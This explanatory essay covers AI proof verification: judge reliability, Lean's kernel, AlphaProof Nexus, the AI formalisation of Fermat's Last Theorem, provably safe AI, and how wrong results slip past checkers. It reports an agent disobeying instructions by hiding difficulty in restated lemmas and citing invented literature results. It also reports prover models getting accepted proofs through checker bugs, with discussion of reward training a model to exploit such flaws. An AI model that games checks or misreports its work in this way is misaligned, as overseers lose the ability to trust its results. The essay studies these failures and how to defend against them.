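Song and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no gain from self-checking on factual questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and having it filter its own answers changed this by less than one percentage point. The models were older, but the difference in results probably has more to do with where the wrong answers came from. Their verifier had to reject mistakes that the same model had just made and was presumably prone to accept, whereas the wrong scores in the basketball test came from the researchers.

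A test using pop charts provides some evidence for this explanation. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a certain song had held a certain place in the American singles chart in a given week. The models rejected wrong songs picked at random from the top ten more often than wrong songs that had held that place a week earlier or later. A verifier's score on factual questions therefore depends heavily on who chooses the wrong answers and how.

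### What counts as solving

Whether a model checks better than it solves depends on how many attempts it gets, because it may fail at a task on one attempt and succeed on another. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares small and frontier models as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Repeated attempts substantially narrowed the gap between them in finding a solution at all. The small models were also worse at recognising which solutions had succeeded, and more attempts don't fix that. A model that reaches the right answer once in 50 attempts has in one sense solved the problem, but its user still needs to know which attempt to keep.

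Whether models check better than they solve also depends on the size of each task. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) discusses an earlier finding about test *oracles*, pieces of code that specify what a program's result should be. Language models were better at writing an oracle than at judging which oracles were correct. The writer only had to produce one test, while the judge had to deal with whatever code it received. This resembles Wentworth's example of the halting program, where the generator can pick an easy case and the verifier can't. In the paper's own experiments, the writer had a larger task, listing every acceptable answer to a question. Models then judged single candidates better than they wrote complete lists, as is usual.

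*The Verification Horizon* argues that for today's coding agents, checking a program has become harder than producing one. Agents can easily produce complex programs, but any test or judge only approximates what the user wanted. This compares checking a program with producing any program, whether or not it is correct.

In creative work there may be no exact check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) suggests informally that the advantage of checking is especially large there, because a writer has to produce something both good and original, while a reader only has to judge it. The paper also notes that choosing outputs with an approximate judge raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any of them is good.

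### Proofs and newer models

By mid-2026, models could write many advanced proofs but were still unreliable at judging them. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on 31 problems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. A specially trained verifier graded the models' own proofs, and the models judged 91 other proofs that experts had marked. To get credit for a verdict, a model also had to give reasons that agreed with the experts' analysis.

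| Model | Own proofs graded correct | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 62% | 53% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 96% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 68% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 99% | 41% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36% | 82% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 96% | 32% |

Across the 11 models tested, those that were better at writing proofs were generally better at rejecting wrong ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). But they also tended to reject more of the correct proofs, so skill at writing proofs correlated only weakly (0.21) with a combined score for checking. GLM-5.2 had the highest combined score, although four other models in the table wrote correct proofs more often.

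As a verifier, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 proofs in the full set of 888. In 94 of those cases it was too strict, treating something minor, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a serious error. A user who wants every detail spelled out might not mind that. Its 112 wrongful acceptances are harder to excuse. In 25 of them it missed a structural error, such as an incomplete argument, although it rarely made such errors in its own proofs.

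Kong and colleagues excluded proofs that were easy to judge, so models would probably do better on an ordinary mix. The matched comparison is also small, and developers have released stronger models since July. The scores shouldn't be taken as current limits, but they show that models can improve at writing proofs without improving as much at checking them.

Extra information can make a verifier's job much easier. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared models' grades with experts' grades for olympiad solutions into which people had inserted errors. On its measure of agreement, 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. No model scored above 0.53 when it saw only the problem and the solution. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, the models did better on average, but all stayed below 0.70. Agreement between two experts was 0.76.

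A verifier that has a reference solution doesn't have to solve the problem itself. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that, with a reference solution, the best cheap models matched frontier models at grading proofs pass or fail, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. This is useful for grading exams but not for checking proofs of open problems, which have no reference solution.

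Developers can also improve the checking procedure. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on coding, robotics and medical tasks from using finer scores, repeating the evaluation and splitting the criteria into parts. How the repeated verdicts are combined also matters. Pandit and colleagues found that a majority vote among many quick checks barely helped one model, while letting it reason for longer helped a lot.

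Kong and colleagues instead accepted a proof only if their trained verifier approved it in all eight separate checks. On proofs not used in its training, this raised the share of incorrect proofs it rejected from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 81% to 79%. As with repeated reviews of a program, this doesn't help with an error that every check misses.

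## How does a proof checker make untrusted search usable?

A language model that checks proofs will accept some wrong ones, and the more attempts it checks, the more errors get through. A proof checker such as Lean's kernel avoids this problem by applying fixed rules to every step. If the kernel has no bugs, an AI can submit a million wrong proofs and none will pass. Users can therefore search for proofs with any system, even one they don't trust.

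### From a tactic to a kernel check

In Lean, every expression has a type, written after a colon. For example, `3 : Nat` means that 3 is a natural number. Propositions are types too, and `h : P` means that `h` is a proof of `P`. Checking a proof is therefore much like checking that a program never puts text where a number should go.

Freer and Subramanian give a small example. If A and B are both true, then B and A are both true:

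```lean
theorem swap {A B : Prop} (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the formal statement that a proof `h` of "A and B" yields a proof of "B and A". The lines after `by` are *tactics*, small programs that build a proof. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into two smaller goals, B and A. The right half of `h` proves B, and the left half proves A.

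The tactics produce a *proof term*, a single expression that contains the whole argument:

```lean
fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

This is a function that takes any proof of "A and B", splits it and joins the halves in the opposite order. A user could also have typed the term without using tactics.

The kernel receives the statement and the term. It works out what each part of the term proves, starting from the smallest:

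| Part of the term | What it proves |
|---|---|
| `h` | A ∧ B (given) |
| `h.right` | B |
| `h.left` | A |
| `And.intro h.right h.left` | B ∧ A |

The last line matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If a bug in a tactic or a malicious author produced `And.intro h.left h.right` instead, the kernel would compute that this term proves A ∧ B and reject it, because the statement is B ∧ A.

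The same holds for tactics that do far more, such as `simp`, which searches for ways to simplify a goal, and tactics that call an AI model. A bug in any of them can waste time or prevent Lean from finding a proof, but it can't make the kernel accept a bad term. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes tactics as programs that nobody has to trust.

The kernel does have to be right, and its small size helps. Lean's standard kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++. Programmers have also written independent kernels, including nanoda in Rust and Lean4Lean in Lean itself. If two kernels give different results for the same proof, at least one has a bug. Lean's developers run a website where anyone can submit another kernel.

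Users also need to know what a proof assumes. Lean's mathematics normally rests on three standard axioms, one of which lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty type without specifying the element. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on. It also shows whether the proof relies on `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal without proving it. A file containing `sorry` still compiles, so people and AI systems can outline a proof first and fill the gaps later.

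Lean also lets users give up some of this assurance for speed. The tactic `decide` settles a question by running a calculation inside the kernel. `native_decide` runs the calculation as compiled code, which can be 10,000 times faster, but the user then has to trust Lean's compiler as well. The use of `native_decide` shows up in the proof's list of axioms.

### Automath, LCF and proofs that travel

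The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn started Automath, one of the first systems for checking mathematics by computer, in the late 1960s. It wrote out each proof in full so that a separate program could check it. A proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after this design, if it produces proofs that can be verified by a checker small and simple enough for a sceptical user to inspect or even write.

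Robin Milner's LCF system, from the 1970s, kept the trusted part small in another way. An earlier version had stored whole proofs and tended to run out of memory. Milner's team designed a programming language, ML, in which theorems had their own protected type. Only a few trusted functions, one for each rule of logic, could create a value of that type. One function took the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returned the theorem "B". Users could write any search program, but it could only obtain a theorem by calling those functions.

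LCF could discard each proof step after checking it, which saved memory but left nothing for anyone else to check. Lean keeps the proof term, so a user who doubts one kernel can check the term with another. Some modern systems combine outside search with a trusted core. Jiang and colleagues describe one, Sledgehammer, which sends a goal from the proof assistant Isabelle to external provers and then tries to rebuild their proof inside Isabelle.

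In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to software from strangers and called the method *proof-carrying code*. A computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program must never read memory outside its own area. The program's author sends the code with a proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's computer uses the code to work out the formula that the proof must establish, and runs the program only if the proof passes the check. If someone alters the code on the way, the formula changes and the old proof will usually fail. If the proof still passes, the altered code obeys the policy too.

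SAT solvers, programs for problems like 3-SAT, now supply proofs as well. A solution is its own certificate, but when a solver reports that none exists, a user would otherwise have to trust a complicated program. Modern solvers can therefore write out a list of facts they derived, each simple to check from the earlier ones. Take the formula made of these four clauses:

$$(a \lor b), \quad (a \lor \neg b), \quad (\neg a \lor b), \quad (\neg a \lor \neg b).$$

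The solver's first derived fact is "$a$ is true". To check it, suppose that $a$ is false. The first clause then requires $b$ to be true and the second requires it to be false, which is impossible. With $a$ true, the last two clauses also require $b$ to be both true and false, so the formula has no solution.

Such a proof can be much longer than the formula. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to show that every way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue gives the same colour to all three numbers in some solution of $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, which is too much for any person to read, but a simple program could check it.

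### How AlphaProof Nexus searches

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) applied this division of labour to open research problems. Their system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, combines language models with Lean.

A user gives the system a Lean file that contains the statement to prove, with `sorry` where the proof should be. Markers in the file show which parts the AI may change. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then edits the file. It can add definitions and smaller lemmas, and can leave gaps in their proofs with `sorry`. Tsoukalas and colleagues call such a file a *sketch*. After each edit, Lean compiles the sketch and returns any error messages, which the model uses for its next attempt.

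When the model ends a session, a validator called SafeVerify compares the resulting sketch with the original statement. Without this check, a model that can edit the file could swap the theorem for an easier one or add the conclusion as an axiom. If the sketch fails, the system goes back to the previous version. If it passes but still has gaps, the model adds a comment about what it learned, and the next session starts from there. The search ends when a sketch passes with no gaps.

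The basic agent runs several copies of this loop independently. A second design can also send gaps in a proof to AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system trained by reinforcement learning to prove theorems in Lean. AlphaProof returns a proof of the missing step, a disproof, or a report that it found neither.

A third design lets the copies share their sketches. Lean only passes or fails a proof, so it can't rank unfinished sketches. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore compares seven sketches at a time and favours those whose gaps look routine over those that leave out the main idea. These comparisons give each sketch an Elo rating, as in chess. The program usually continues from highly rated sketches but sometimes tries ones it has rarely used. The full agent combines this shared pool with AlphaProof.

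The model that rates the sketches is a fallible judge, like those in the previous section. Its mistakes can misdirect the search, but they can't make the checker accept a wrong proof.

For example, the system solved a problem that mathematicians posed in 1996. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let B be the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem was to determine whether the sums of a number in A and a number in B always make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N gets.

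The agent guessed that the answer was no and wrote a proof sketch with four unproved steps. AlphaProof proved three, which were bounds on the sizes of the sets, but failed on the fourth, which contained most of the difficulty. The agent then split that step up, adding one lemma that some powers of 3 lie very close to powers of 4 and another that the sums leave large gaps at those sizes. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved both lemmas and the step that combined them.

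### What it solved and where it failed

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, using up to 3,000 sessions per problem. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. The cost was a few hundred dollars per solved problem, not counting the 344 problems it failed to solve.

A search with so many failures would be hard to use without a proof checker. If every unsuccessful session had ended with a wrong proof, a judge that mistakenly accepted only 0.1% of wrong proofs, with independent errors, would still have accepted wrong proofs for more than 300 of the unsolved problems, alongside the nine real solutions.

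Experts still had to confirm that each Lean statement matched the original problem, but they could wait until the agent had proved it. They then had nine statements to examine closely instead of 353.

The team also tried 492 open questions from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini translated these into Lean and could have mistranslated them, so before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the first few terms of the sequence, as defined in Lean, were correct. It proved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly translated and not previously proved.

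The full agent's extra machinery mattered less than the team had expected. When they later ran the basic agent on the nine Erdős problems, it solved all of them, though at a higher cost on the hardest. Because this comparison covers only problems that the full agent had already solved, it doesn't show how many of the 353 the basic agent would have solved, or whether it would have solved any that the full agent missed. The language model mattered a great deal, since versions of the basic agent with smaller models solved none of the nine. AlphaProof on its own also solved none.

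Some of the proofs showed that a question was ambiguous. Two of the Erdős problems concerned the "density" of a set, and their Lean versions used *natural density*, the limit of the set's share of the first n whole numbers as n grows. For some sets, this limit doesn't exist. After the agent found proofs based on this reading, the team changed the statements to use lower density in one problem and upper density in the other, and the agent solved them again.

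Something similar happened with a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent couldn't immediately solve the complex case. Numerical calculations then produced a possible counterexample, and the agent proved that it worked.

Sketches for the unsolved problems had two common flaws that made them look better than they were. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, then marked that lemma `sorry`, even when instructed not to. In other sketches, the agent justified a gap by calling the lemma an established result in the literature, but the researchers checked these results and found that the agent had invented them.

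A tired referee might accept "this follows from a known result" in a written proof. In Lean, each of these lemmas remained a gap until the agent proved it, so neither habit could produce a false solution. An agent can use any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Lean's mathematics library, *Mathlib*, because the kernel has already checked their proofs. Relying on Mathlib is also a limitation. The system did best in areas that the library covers well, such as combinatorics and number theory, and it could not solve most of the Erdős problems.

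### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Formalising a long proof used to take people years. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that they wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib contains. They produced about six billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), or roughly 460 per line of the proof, so most of what they wrote was reasoning, reviews and failed attempts.

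The agents followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, so the mathematics wasn't new, but the proof's size made the project difficult. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built partly by researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

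Each statement in the tree has its own entry. An agent can prove it by assuming other statements, which become new entries for other agents to prove. For example, one agent can show that lemmas 1 and 2 imply the theorem while two others work on the lemmas. Nobody has to understand the whole argument, and an agent that returns to the project can see what is still unproved.

Agents in this arrangement can waste a lot of work on false lemmas, so other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. The reviewers made mistakes too. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that one agent approved on the last day. Another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. If both had missed it, the agents could have wasted days, but Lean would not have accepted a proof of the lemma.

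Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved on the evening of 17 August, but the check was incomplete. The platform had compiled each entry separately and assumed the statements it depended on, so two lemmas whose proofs relied on each other could both appear proved. The team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and built them as a single Lean project. The build would have failed if the final theorem had depended on a `sorry` or on any axiom beyond the three standard ones.

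The team then checked the proof with two outside tools, and both accepted it. One, comparator, confirmed that the final statement was the intended one and sent the whole proof through Lean's kernel again. The other was nanoda, an independent kernel, with small changes to make it faster.

Anthropic also asked Kevin Buzzard to examine the code. Buzzard leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise a more modern proof of the theorem. AI-written code could in theory delete his files while it compiled, and the kernel, which only checks proofs, wouldn't prevent that. He therefore opened the files in a *sandbox*, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer.

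His computer soon ran out of memory. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he recalls telling Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that the code then compiled and passed comparator, though it took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib.

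Checking was still much less work than writing the proof. Anthropic says a full build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine of that size. If all 96 cores were busy throughout, a four-core laptop with enough memory would need about six days. Anyone can repeat the check in principle, but most people will have to rely on someone with a large computer.

The final statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is only a few lines long, and a mathematician who knows Lean can read it in a minute. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compared a selection of the lemmas used to prove it with the published papers and found that some covered only the special cases the proof needed. That doesn't weaken the final theorem, but mathematicians shouldn't cite those lemmas as the general results they are named after.

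Buzzard thought mathematicians learned essentially nothing new about Fermat's Last Theorem from the formal proof, since he had already been 99.9% sure the original proof was right. But he was excited about what it showed AI could do. If AI can formalise thousands of pages in 11 days, it can start checking new research as mathematicians produce it and exposing gaps in older work.

### Demanding proofs of safety

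In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that people should control powerful AI the same way, by running an advanced system only if it comes with a proof that it meets requirements they have set. The AI could be far more intelligent than its users and could find the proof by methods they don't understand. The users would need to trust only the checker, much as the owner of a computer does with proof-carrying code.

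Proving things about today's AI models is hard because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training rather than rules someone wrote. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using AI to work out what a trained model has learned, rewrite it as an ordinary program, and prove that the program meets the requirements. If the rewriting went wrong, the proof would fail or the program would be less capable, but a program with a valid proof would still meet the requirements.

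David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that the AI's behaviour stays within the specification if the model is right. The proof may limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

A proof about a delivery drone's software can't by itself show that the drone won't hurt anyone. It has to assume facts about the physical world, such as that the camera will notice a child behind a hedge and that the battery won't catch fire. "Hurt" is also hard to define, since it might include frightening a horse that then throws its rider. The problem is much worse for an AI system that gives advice or runs a company, because its effects depend on how people respond. It resembles Wentworth's difficulty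 with the fridge.

A wrong model can easily matter more than anything the proof establishes. Let $p$ be the limit that the proof places on the probability of harm when the model is right, and let $q$ be the probability that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le p + q.$$

If $p$ is one in a million and $q$ is 1%, the total can still be as high as about 1%. A better model could reduce it much more than a better proof could.

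Supporters of the approach reply that the model doesn't have to predict the world exactly and the specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. The designers could require the drone to stay at least ten metres from every person. Their model could allow for any wind up to a certain speed and for people running in any direction. A proof that covers all these cases doesn't depend on predicting which one will happen. If the drone measures a stronger wind than the model allows for, it can land.

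This is a good answer for machines with narrow jobs, and engineers already design bridges and aircraft with similar safety margins. However, requiring a drone to allow for every possible movement will rule out many flights that would have been safe. For general-purpose AI, nobody has a comparable list of limits that would make it safe to let a system persuade voters or carry out its own research, and a list that left out one dangerous route would give false reassurance.

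In 2026 this kind of proof is most advanced for software, where engineers can often say exactly what a program should do. Lean's developers describe a project in which a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The translation passed zlib's tests, and the AI proved that compressing and then decompressing data always returns the original, for data within a set size limit. A program that never made any file smaller could also satisfy this theorem, so the ordinary tests were still useful.

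Amazon goes further with Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Freer and Subramanian report that Amazon releases no new version until its Lean model, proofs and tests have all passed. The proofs exposed four bugs that testing had missed. But they apply to a 1,700-line model in Lean, while customers use a separate 15,700-line Rust program. Amazon relies on testing to check that the program behaves like the model, and runs 100 million comparison tests every night.

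Other projects try to prove properties of the working code itself. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation has joined the messaging service Signal and Lean's developers in Signal Shot, an effort to verify both Signal's protocol and the Rust code that implements it. The tool Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean, where people and AI systems can write the proofs.

These projects let people use AI-written software without trusting the AI that wrote it. None of them proves anything about how an AI model will behave. To prove that kind of thing, researchers would still have to turn a large trained model into something they can reason about and write down what it must never do.

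## How does a wrong result get past a proof checker?

A wrong result can get past a proof checker in three ways. The kernel can have a bug that makes it accept an invalid proof. The proof can rest on an assumption that nobody has proved. Or the proof can be valid, but for a different statement from the one its readers have in mind. This last problem is far more common than kernel bugs, although kernel bugs attract the most attention.

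### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a simple procedure. Start with any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Then repeat. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so a proof of it can also be used to "prove" that the conjecture is true. The disproof therefore revealed a bug in the kernel but gave no evidence about the conjecture.

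Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel never checked whether a certain part of one complicated kind of definition had the right type. The logic behind Lean was sound, but the program didn't fully implement it.

Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug, because Lean's front end, which turns what a user writes into terms for the kernel, did make the check. The disproof used a program that ran inside Lean and sent a definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura thought this was misguided because an attacker can also bypass the front end by writing Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions itself.

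The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda did check the expression in the disproof that Lean's kernel never inspected, but an unrelated bug made the old version wrongly accept it. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and the fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested instead that AI models had recently become good enough to find this kind of bug. Another case from the same month fits his suggestion. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a release on 22 July fixed a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

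Lean's developers had a fix for the Collatz bug ready an hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day. They then added tests based on the disproof and tightened the kernel's checks on such definitions. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped them search for more bugs with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. It found several other mistakes in the kernel, which the developers also fixed.

Lean isn't unusual in this. Researchers using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

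### How much does a second kernel help?

Checking a proof again with the same kernel helps against some attacks. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug that Hulin found. The tool comparator avoids this when it checks a proof, so it wasn't affected. But according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), an attacker could exploit the Collatz bug even when the user ran comparator. A kernel that lacks a check will miss the same error every time, so the user needs a kernel with different code to catch it.

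Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that a second kernel is worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written two days after the Collatz fix, he said he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. He compares storing whole proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first breaks down that the spare doesn't work either.

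Paulson prefers a smaller kernel because less can go wrong in it. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining new types, and he had heard that the Collatz bug was in those rules. Systems such as HOL Light start from a few basic principles and use them to construct such types outside the kernel, where a mistake can't lead to a contradiction. This takes much more work, but the developers only have to do it once. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

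His claim about independent checkers soon looked too pessimistic. On 1 August de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the bugs the OpenAI search had found. Nobody had used those bugs to publish a false theorem, so this isn't quite the example Paulson asked for. But it shows that a second kernel would have rejected such a theorem.

Two kernels can accept the same wrong proof because of different bugs. The Collatz disproof combined two different bugs in this way. Still, an attacker needs a usable bug in both kernels, which is less likely than a bug in one. Suppose each kernel has a 10% chance of containing a usable bug, and an attacker can always combine them. If the chances are independent, two kernels will both fail 1% of the time and five will all fail 0.001% of the time.

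Kernels often aren't independent, though. Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug as well, because its developer had copied that part of the design from the official kernel. If there is a probability $c$ that all the kernels share a flaw, and each otherwise fails independently with probability $a$, the probability that all $k$ of them fail is

$$c + (1-c)\,a^k.$$

With $c$ at 1% and $a$ at 10%, this is about 2% for two kernels and just over 1% for five. Adding more kernels can't bring it below 1%. Reducing $c$ requires a different kind of evidence, such as a proof that a kernel's rules are right.

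*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, one of Lean's kernels, which Claude wrote in Lean under Breitner's close supervision. Claude also proved that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. If the proof is right and set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm can't accept a proof of `False`. Con-leche is also fast, checking the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

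This is partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in that kernel could have let a mistake through, but only if Claude's proof happened to use the bug. The compiler that builds con-leche could also introduce an error. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and used Aeneas, the tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. An attacker would then probably need separate bugs in the Lean and Rust compilers, or in their supporting code.

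Since October, Lean has come with four extra kernels, and a single command runs a proof through all of them. De Moura says the current way of running outside kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion.

### Proofs the kernel never checked

A proof can appear to have passed when the kernel hasn't checked it. This happened in 2025 with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, report that at least three of its claimed solutions to competition problems relied on a bug in Lean's front end. A tactic that searches for useful theorems could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked, and Lean didn't show its usual warning about a gap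 in the proof.

Researchers discussed the case on Lean's online forum, in the thread *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025). Jason Rute pointed out there that running the kernel again wouldn't have exposed the problem. If the front end drops a theorem, the kernel still accepts what is left. The checker also has to confirm that the theorem is there, that its statement hasn't changed and that it uses only permitted axioms. For this reason, Comparator and SafeVerify, the validator in AlphaProof Nexus, compare the submitted theorem with the original.

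GasStationManager, who started the thread, was more worried about the training method. If the checker has a flaw, the model may find it by accident, and the reward for an accepted proof will then train it to use the flaw again, even without any intention to cheat. Rute noted that nobody in the discussion had seen DeepSeek's reasoning traces, and that the model may have treated the faulty step as legitimate.

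GasStationManager suggested including some statements known to be false among the training problems. If the model "proves" one, the developers know the checker is broken. A variation is to include both a statement and its negation. But if developers discard every model they catch this way, they may end up with one that exploits the checker only on statements that aren't traps.

GasStationManager also asked two language models, o3 and Claude Opus 4, to read one of the faulty DeepSeek proofs without running Lean. Both noticed the line that didn't prove anything, but they also rejected another DeepSeek proof that Lean had properly checked. They could be useful for flagging suspect proofs, but not for determining whether those proofs are correct.

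A flaw elsewhere in Lean can have a similar effect. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows Lean displaying its usual check marks beside a tiny, meaningless proof of the theorem, so someone looking at the screen would have thought the proof had passed. The kernel's rules were fine, but the code Lean uses to handle text had a flaw.

### Unproved assumptions

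Even a correct kernel accepts whatever axioms it is given. If a file, or any file it imports, contains an axiom that the Collatz conjecture is false, a one-line proof that cites the axiom will pass. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a proof depends on, but someone has to read the list and know which ones to expect.

Relying on Lean's compiler through `native_decide` is a real risk, since Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of `False`. But not every proof that uses it is suspicious. GasStationManager found `native_decide` in 11 published solutions by another model, Kimina-Prover, and in the example they looked at most closely, it only counted the members of a small set.

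The list of axioms a theorem depends on can also change between versions of Lean, even if its written proof stays the same. *The Footprint Moved*, published on the website Artificial Wasteland, describes a one-line theorem about even remainders that used two standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in Lean 4.36.0. The new release had removed a library proof of a routine fact about equality, so Lean used another proof of the same fact, which relied on the axiom of choice. The change was harmless because all three axioms are standard, but a published list of axioms should include the version of Lean that produced it.

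### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Kevin Buzzard, who examined Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, gives a simple example of a wrong statement in a November post on Xena. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}, \quad n \ge 3 \implies a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

A statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that lets $a$, $b$ and $c$ be any natural numbers is false in Lean, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, since a well-formed statement doesn't have to be true. To express Fermat's theorem, the statement must also require $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be positive.

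Someone would probably notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement with a sound kernel. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and people are less likely to suspect a problem.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. The conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis used this convention to replace the requirement that the two primes add up to the target with a weaker one, which the primes 3 and 3 satisfy for every even number from 6 upwards.

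Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the weaker statement it proves is true. Trying a few numbers immediately exposed the problem. For a target of 20, the proof gave 3 and 3, which add up to 6. In a larger test, the pair was wrong for every one of the 999,998 targets except 6.

Lean has other conventions, such as defining both division by zero and the real square root of −1 as zero. These conventions make formal proofs more convenient to write, but an author who forgets them can easily write a statement that doesn't mean what they intended.

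### Defects in benchmarks

Researchers test AI theorem provers on collections of formal statements, so errors in those statements affect the scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined 13 versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 findings. Most were warnings, such as a division where the statement didn't rule out a zero divisor. For 398 of the findings, the program confirmed a defect, such as a statement with a counterexample, contradictory assumptions or an unsound axiom.

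These numbers don't give an error rate. Several versions contain the same problems, so one defect can be counted more than once. But automatic checks miss many errors, because they can't test whether a statement has the meaning its author intended.

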